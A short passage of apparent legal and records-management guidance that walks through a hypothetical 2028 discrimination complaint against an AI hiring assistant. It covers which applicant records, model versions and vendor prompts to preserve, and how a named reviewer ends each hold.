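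Suppose a Californian applicant for a warehouse job complains in June 2028 that the assistant marked her down for working part-time. The firm should preserve the records of the 600 people who applied for that vacancy, the relevant versions of the assistant, the test results and the messages about the fault. At 30 kilobytes per application, the applicants' records total 18 megabytes. The German logs from the same weeks might help show how the assistant treated part-time workers, but the firm can first offer statistics from them and delete the CVs on schedule. If the judge wants more, the firm can preserve a numbered sample.

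The firm must also write to the vendor that day and ask it to notify the model company, which may have the only copy of some prompts and deletes them after 30 days. Each hold needs a named person who reviews it every few months and ends it in writing when the dispute is over. Normal deletion then resumes, starting with the records whose deletion dates have already passed.
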